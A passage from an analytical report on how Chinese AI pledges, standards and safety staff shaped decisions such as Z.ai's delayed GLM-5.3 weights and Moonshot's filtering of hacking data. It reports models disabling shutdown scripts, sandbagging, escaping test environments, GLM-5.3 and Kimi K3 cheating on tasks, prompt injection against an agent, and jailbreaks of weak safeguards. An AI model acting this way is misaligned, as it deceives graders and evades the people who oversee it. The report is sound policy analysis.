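The link to a ministry could make these promises riskier to break than purely private ones. Singer thinks it gives them particular weight. The alliance's working groups issued recommendations and a pledge in 2019 and 2020, and he notes that the recommendations became the foundation for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Safety staff could therefore argue that the company should do now what the law may soon require. That argument depends on a forecast about regulation, though, and Singer describes no penalty for a company that ignores the pledge in the meantime.

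Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether signatories comply. Neither Singer, who wrote a month after the signing, nor the China Media Project, which wrote later in 2025, mentions any signatory's account of what it had done to comply. The promise of openness is the easiest to check. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch.

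These figures are an imperfect test of the pledge, because they include models released before December 2024 and the companies may have run tests they didn't publish. But the sample covers all six developers that an applicant is likely to consider. An employee who wants safety results published before launch would be asking these companies to do something they have very rarely done.

In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed another set of AIIA-led commitments, this time on the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* mentions the commitments only in passing and does not say who signed or what they promised, so it is hard to judge how staff could use them. Soon afterwards, several government agencies warned that hidden instructions in web pages could trick OpenClaw, an agent that had spread quickly in China,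 into leaking data. The AIIA then concentrated on the cloud providers that host such agents, collecting good practices and running security tests. Alibaba and ByteDance both have cloud businesses, so their agent safety staff could warn managers that outsiders might soon test the product.

### Do the Chinese and Western pledges mean the same thing?

Singer sees the AIIA Commitments as evidence that Chinese and Western developers are converging. The AIIA and Seoul pledges both cover red-teaming, openness about risks and research into the dangers of large models, and some of the wording is identical, so the Chinese drafters probably modelled their text on Seoul's. Singer also sees a precedent in 2023, when China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, a British-led statement on AI risks. On this reading, Beijing often presents an idea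 as Chinese before joining an international effort based on it.

Singer also writes that the Seoul Commitments centre on limits that a company will not cross, while the Chinese ones concentrate more on data, infrastructure and open-source projects. Singer suggests that limits on models may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI. The Chinese pledge is weakest on these limits, which a researcher who wanted to delay a release would need most.

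The China Media Project replies that similar words can describe political control. Chinese safety standards also require red-teaming, but many of the test questions are about politics. A body central to drafting the standards helped write a set of sample questions that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". Work on the standards had begun by February 2024, so the companies knew about them when they signed the pledge that December. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to them. The China Media Project concludes that the standards are probably a fair guide to what the pledge means by safety.

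That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The standards show what companies must do before a launch, but a company could test for political content because the law requires it and also test whether its model helps with cyberattacks because it pledged to. Singer's evidence is limited too, since the wording of a new pledge can't show how companies will act on it. The ambiguity matters inside a company because a manager who doesn't want to pay for tests of pathogen risks can say that the existing content tests count as red-teaming. That would be harder to argue if the pledge set specific limits for specific risks.

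### What the law requires before a launch

Regulation gives some safety staff much more leverage than a pledge, because a launch depends on it. The detailed requirements for filing a public chatbot come from TC260, the national committee that drafts cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Under TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a developer had to do the following:

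1. Assess each source of training data before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of its content was illegal or "unhealthy". The developer then checked the collected data again and filtered it.
2. Train the people who label data, and give them written rules for all 31 listed risks. At least one reviewer had to approve every safety label.
3. Treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality during training, and check what users type for safety problems.
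4. Test the model with banks of questions, including questions that check when it refuses to answer.
5. File the model with the internet regulator and submit a report on these assessments.
6. Monitor the service after launch, and correct problems through further training.

Nearly all of this concerns content. Besides political speech, the 31 risks include discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. Other clauses protect personal information, copyright and children. TC260 addressed severe risks in one sentence, telling developers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks such as malware and biological or chemical weapons. The sentence set no test that a model had to pass.

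Three national standards have since replaced the 2024 requirements. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) dates their final versions to April 2025, while the China Media Project dates them to March. They took effect in November 2025. The first sets the basic requirements, the second covers data for training and fine-tuning, and the third covers data labelling. All three are officially "recommended", but companies have to follow them in practice because they must submit material such as keyword lists and test datasets when they register a model. The new versions also require tests in every language a service supports and at least 200 items of fine-tuning data for each risk.

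TC260 left the sentence about severe risks out of the draft national standard and did not restore it in the final version. In 2024, a researcher who wanted to test whether a model helps with biological weapons could at least cite that sentence from an official document on filing, but the standards that replaced that document contain no equivalent.

The content rules may still help safety staff indirectly. A company that has to filter data, label risks and monitor a service needs people and tools to do so, and must involve them during training. Frontier safety researchers could adapt the same filters. But the rules also give managers a reason to spend the safety budget on political content first, because failing a political test can block a launch, while skipping a pathogen test will not.

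The requirements also cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. So they don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally, even though such a model could also try to evade its developers' control. The 2025 standards extend content controls to models that run on a user's own device, but Concordia AI says it is unclear how anyone could enforce this for open-source models that customers install themselves.

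### What Framework 3.0 adds

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, gives severe risks much more attention. The risks it lists are models that take permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive testers and hide what they can do. It also describes reported cases in which models disabled a shutdown script, did badly on a test on purpose, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It further covers cyberattacks that an agent starts by itself and the possibility that self-improving AI will outrun human control.

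The framework also covers open weights. TC260 notes that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. An employee who wants to delay the release of weights could cite this as a clear official statement of the problem.

Officials were worried about loss of control before version 3.0 of the framework, although Thorbecke presents it as an addition in that version. In October 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reported that this worry was growing, as was worry about abuse of open-source models. The bigger change in 2026 was the attention to agents, according to Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, interviewed in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a Chinese-language news page on 华侨网. Agents and robots now have their own risk categories, and the framework has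 an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

Wen also explains that the framework is guidance, not law, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. This makes it more useful to safety staff than an ordinary policy paper. TC260 wrote it under the guidance of the internet regulator, which also decides whether a model can launch, so a manager would be unwise to dismiss it. Outsiders don't know whether the regulator has ever held up a model because of a severe risk. Without a known case, an employee who cites the framework is predicting what officials might care about.

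Two developments in 2026 give some reason to take that prediction seriously. At the Shanghai AI conference in July, Xi Jinping made his first known reference to losing control of AI specifically, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford. The same commentary expresses doubt that Xi meant alignment problems as safety researchers understand them. In February, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. But CAICT publishes results without naming the companies, so a bad score causes little embarrassment, and its test plans for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks.

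A law could make this guidance mandatory. The recent revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no new binding obligations for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Thorbecke reports that officials have now announced plans for legislation on the full life cycle of AI. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences want such a law to require developers to monitor for loss of control and take technical measures against a catastrophe. These requirements would give frontier safety researchers some of the leverage that compliance staff already have. But the government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 also promised a draft AI law, and the 2025 plan replaced that promise with a vaguer phrase about the healthy development of AI.

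### Can company staff help to write the rules?

Some Chinese developers help draft TC260's documents. TC260 listed Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and Shanghai Glow-AI Technology, the company behind MiniMax, among the drafters of the 2024 requirements, along with universities, cybersecurity agencies and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The list does not include DeepSeek or Moonshot. In January 2026, Alibaba Cloud and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, were among the drafters of TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide to the safe use of AI applications.

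The public record does not show whether safety staff influenced these documents. TC260 lists the main individual drafters of the 2024 requirements by name but not by employer, and does not say who proposed which clause. Some later changes made the rules less demanding. TC260 dropped the sentence on severe risks and cut the share of labelled data that must be about safety from 30% in the draft standard to 3% in the final one. Companies had an obvious interest in that cut, though there is no evidence that they asked for it. An employee who joins a drafting group presumably speaks for the company, which may want lighter rules than the employee does.

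TC260 set up a dedicated AI safety working group in March 2026. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting. The four vice-chairs all come from state bodies, so no developer is in the leadership. Company staff may have more influence over the technical detail. TC260's priorities for 2026 include agent safety and guardrails, and the engineers who build agents know things about how agents fail that officials need to learn.

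## Has safety work changed what the companies train or release?

In 2026 two Chinese developers changed a model or its release because the model had become good at hacking. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks in August, and Moonshot announced in October that it had removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The known accounts attribute both decisions to the company, not its safety staff, so any claim that the staff influenced them is an inference.

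### Z.ai delays the weights of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It made the model by giving GLM-5.2 much more post-training, the stage in which a model that has already learned from a large body of text practises particular tasks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find security flaws during this stage by letting it work on cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that this ability developed "faster than we expected". DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that Z.ai meant the model to find flaws but was surprised by how much better it also became at exploiting them.

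The scores that Z.ai published fit that account:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (developing exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved in six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 matched the best American models at finding flaws. It was well behind them at exploiting flaws, but its exploitation scores had more than doubled in one step.

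Z.ai responded with a staged release, in which a company offers a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, quotes Z.ai's plan. Selected security partners would evaluate the model in controlled settings, and wider access would follow. Z.ai would publish the weights once "the necessary safety evaluations and release preparations" were complete. On its own servers, Z.ai would screen requests with a classifier and monitor the model's reasoning.

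This was less strict than it sounds, because Z.ai was withholding the weights but already letting paying customers use the model. On the day of the announcement, Interconnects found it available in Z.ai's Coding Plan, a subscription that starts at $18 a month. The security partners may have had access to hacking abilities that the subscription service blocked, but the plan quoted above doesn't specify how their access differed.

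The delay probably did Z.ai little harm. Z.ai could sell access to the model throughout, while the other companies that host open models had to wait for the weights. It also got publicity for supporting cyber defenders. Its co-founder Tang Jie described the model on X as "ready for cyber defense", KrASIA reported. Still, two weeks is a long time for a company that, by Interconnects' estimate, usually releases a model within days of finishing it, and GLM-5.3 came only 53 days after GLM-5.2.

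### What changed during the two weeks

Z.ai has published a lot about what GLM-5.3 can do but very little about whether its safeguards work. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, identifies the outside testers as researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security teams, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Their trials turned up 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, some of them in Android, Windows and macOS. These flaws were in other people's software, so although the article calls the work red-teaming, the count measures the model's skill and not how often it would refuse to help an attacker.

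The *GLM-5.3* card contains no safety-test results and no list of changes Z.ai made before publishing the weights, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests found a problem, or whether Z.ai would have waited longer if they had. Z.ai had named the length of the delay before the tests were done, which suggests it did not expect them to change much.

Even without any change to the model, the delay could have helped by giving defenders a head start. Z.ai opened a site for disclosing the flaws and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But two weeks is a short time to fix more than 2,000 flaws, and many users install fixes late.

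Later tests suggest that the released model had weak safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple attacks got past them most of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. They published this work through Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Z.ai, so Anthropic has an interest in the result. Whatever the test results, the classifier and the monitoring of the model's reasoning run on Z.ai's servers, so they don't protect copies run elsewhere. If staff spent the two weeks improving those two systems, they made the hosted service safer but did not change the weights. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged on X that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release.

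The result for the previous model, GLM-5.2, is slightly better. In July, the American standards agency NIST (2026) found it potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models against jailbreaks and against attempts to hijack it when it works as an agent. Preventing jailbreaks is one of the tasks of Z.ai's Safety Center, so its staff may have contributed to this result, but nobody has published a comparison of GLM-5.2 with and without the Center's work.

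### Has Z.ai done it again?

On 27 August, TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported that Z.ai had released its next model, GLM-5.3-Flash, together with its weights, while the weights of GLM-5.3 were still due. Users had already been trying the model under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who made it. That gave Z.ai some experience of the model in use, though trying out an anonymous product is not the same as testing it for danger.

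Z.ai may have had a good reason to treat the two models differently. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.3, and smaller models are often less capable. If Z.ai's staff tested the smaller model's hacking ability and found it low enough, skipping the delay was reasonable. Z.ai has not published a safety framework, which would show what level it considers low enough.

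Z.ai added its next flagship, GLM-5.4, to the Coding Plan on 23 November, before publishing a technical introduction or benchmark results, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). The article does not mention weights or safety tests. Offering the model to subscribers first looks like the start of another staged release, but companies also stage releases for ordinary commercial and technical reasons. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, it said it would release the weights later so that it could work out technical details with hosting companies and open-source maintainers, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). A gap between launch and weights is therefore weak evidence of caution unless the company says what it is testing for, and preferably what it found.

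### Moonshot removes hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot changed what it trained its model on. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the company's announcement. Moonshot's developers noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as they scaled up post-training. They traced this to security material in the general data used midway through training, and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. They then removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

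Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a version trained without the filtering. Each had up to three attempts per task to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81.0%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

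The filter removed about a sixth of the unfiltered model's improvement over K3. The released model fails twice as often as the unfiltered one, but it still succeeds at four tasks in five, and anyone can download it once the weights are public. Moonshot ran the test on its own benchmark.

Moonshot said that it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a narrower aim than making the model harmless (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). It added that K3.1 Pro was weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. The filter also left K3.1 Pro weaker at hacking than DeepSeek's open model, V4.1-Flash. On Moonshot's benchmark, V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, below the unfiltered K3.1 Pro but above the released version.

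Safety staff can cite a principle like this in arguments, and most Chinese developers haven't published one. Its weakness is that the limit rises whenever a competitor releases a better hacking model, because Moonshot can then release one too. A researcher who objects has to show that Moonshot's model would extend the frontier, not just that it is dangerous.

The change did Moonshot little commercial harm. The company gave up a high hacking score it could have advertised and presumably used some computing power on the comparison, and the model became slightly less useful to security teams that use it for defence. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general test of coding agents, almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Filtering also has an advantage over a classifier at a company that publishes its weights, because anyone who downloads the weights gets a model with the same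 gap in its knowledge. People can fill the gap with further training, but they need suitable data and some skill.

None of the accounts identifies the people responsible, but someone had to notice the trend, find its causes, build or adapt a benchmark and argue for keeping the filtered version. That is frontier safety work, whatever their job titles, so Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence than GLM-5.3 that such work can change a Chinese model. The case does not show that these people could have stopped the release if the filter had failed, and it is not yet clear whether Moonshot will filter its next model.

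### DeepSeek and reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task, for example when a coding agent alters a test so that faulty code passes. DeepSeek has worked on reducing this in its agents, and Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods in a briefing on 15 October. The work changed how the company trains its models, and it is relevant to loss of control because a model that learns to deceive its grader may also learn to deceive people. But customers don't want an agent that fakes its results, so a developer would want to fix the problem even if it had no interest in severe risks. That makes it hard to count the work as a success for safety staff.

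Z.ai has the same incentive, and its efforts may have made cheating rarer but did not eliminate it. During GLM-5.3's training, Z.ai used a separate AI agent to grade the model's work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the grader's verdicts counted only if it had accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one, and that the company studied the model's attempts at reward hacking and tried to prevent them. In October, the testing firm Irregular nevertheless caught the released model cheating to get correct answers and violating instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

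DeepSeek may do more safety testing than it publishes. An anonymous person familiar with the matter told the South China Morning Post that the company had evaluated its models internally for frontier risks (Chow, *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*). Chow notes that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, do not announce the details of such tests. Even if this single source is right, there is no public sign that a result changed a model or delayed its release.

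### Are the models getting safer overall?

If safety staff had much influence across the industry, independent tests should eventually show it. In its risk monitoring report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a new version of its monitoring platform, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

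The split fits Graylin's view that Chinese developers treat safety mainly as compliance. But these are trends for groups of models, so they can't show which company improved or why. Both reports came out before the releases of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The August result illustrates that danger can grow even as safeguards improve, if models become more capable faster than staff can strengthen the safeguards.

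Tests published in July 2025 by CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, give a rough baseline. CAICT rated nine models from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It put two of the 15 in its high-risk category, nine in medium, three in low and one in the best category, "controllable", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT also found that most of the coding models it examined lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports. More than a year later, hacking was the risk that both Z.ai and Moonshot acted on. CAICT's findings may not have been the reason, since the two companies' models had become far better at hacking in the meantime.

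CAICT has launched a new round of evaluations for 2026. The results could show whether the three companies' safeguards have improved, if the new round repeats enough of the old tests. The benchmark has grown since those tests, so the overall ratings may not be comparable.

### Who or what caused the changes?

Formal regulation is the easiest explanation to test, because the dates of the rules can be compared with those of the companies' decisions. The content rules for launching a model required neither Z.ai's delay nor Moonshot's filter. TC260 published its Framework 3.0 a month after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. As Baptista points out, China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools only a week before Moonshot's announcement, and Moonshot must have started filtering its training data well before the proposal. Moonshot could have known the proposal was coming, and officials may have spoken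 privately to either developer. Xi Jinping's July speech, on which DigiChina collected comments, may also have had some influence, but Xi mentioned loss of control, while the companies acted on hacking.

Concern about reputation abroad fits the timing better, especially for Moonshot. In July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August, according to Constantin, Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for getting out of a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. American and British government institutes had also tested K3's hacking ability and found it modest, with the most severe outcome in none of 41 tasks. That result did little to embarrass Moonshot, but the testing showed the company that foreign governments were watching. Z.ai faced a US administration that appeared to be considering rules for open models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned about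 open models with strong hacking skills, but he did so three days after Z.ai had announced the delay, too late to influence it.

Both of these changes were easy to make and publicise, so a company that mainly wanted to look responsible would choose them, but so would one that cared about the risk and had to keep up with its competitors. Unannounced tests do little for a company's reputation, so if DeepSeek's internal tests took place, the company probably had another reason for them, perhaps Beijing's promotion of the subject or the concerns of its own researchers.

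The evidence is weakest on whether the decisions came from staff advice or executives' own judgement. Executives presumably approved both decisions, and the announcement would be the same whether an executive followed a researcher's recommendation or thought of the idea alone. Technical staff clearly did the work in Moonshot's case, but a founder of Z.ai could have ordered a two-week delay without hearing from the Safety Center. The *GLM-5.3* card doesn't settle the question. Its requested citation is the earlier GLM-5 report, which lists well over a hundred authors without indicating who worked on safety.

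It would be easier to tell whether safety work had changed a model if a company published a dated test report with named authors and said what it changed in response, or if it set a threshold in advance and then delayed a model that crossed it. Former employees could also describe how a decision was made. Without such disclosures, readers may credit safety staff with decisions that executives made for commercial reasons, and they won't learn of any cases where a researcher quietly persuaded colleagues to leave out dangerous data.
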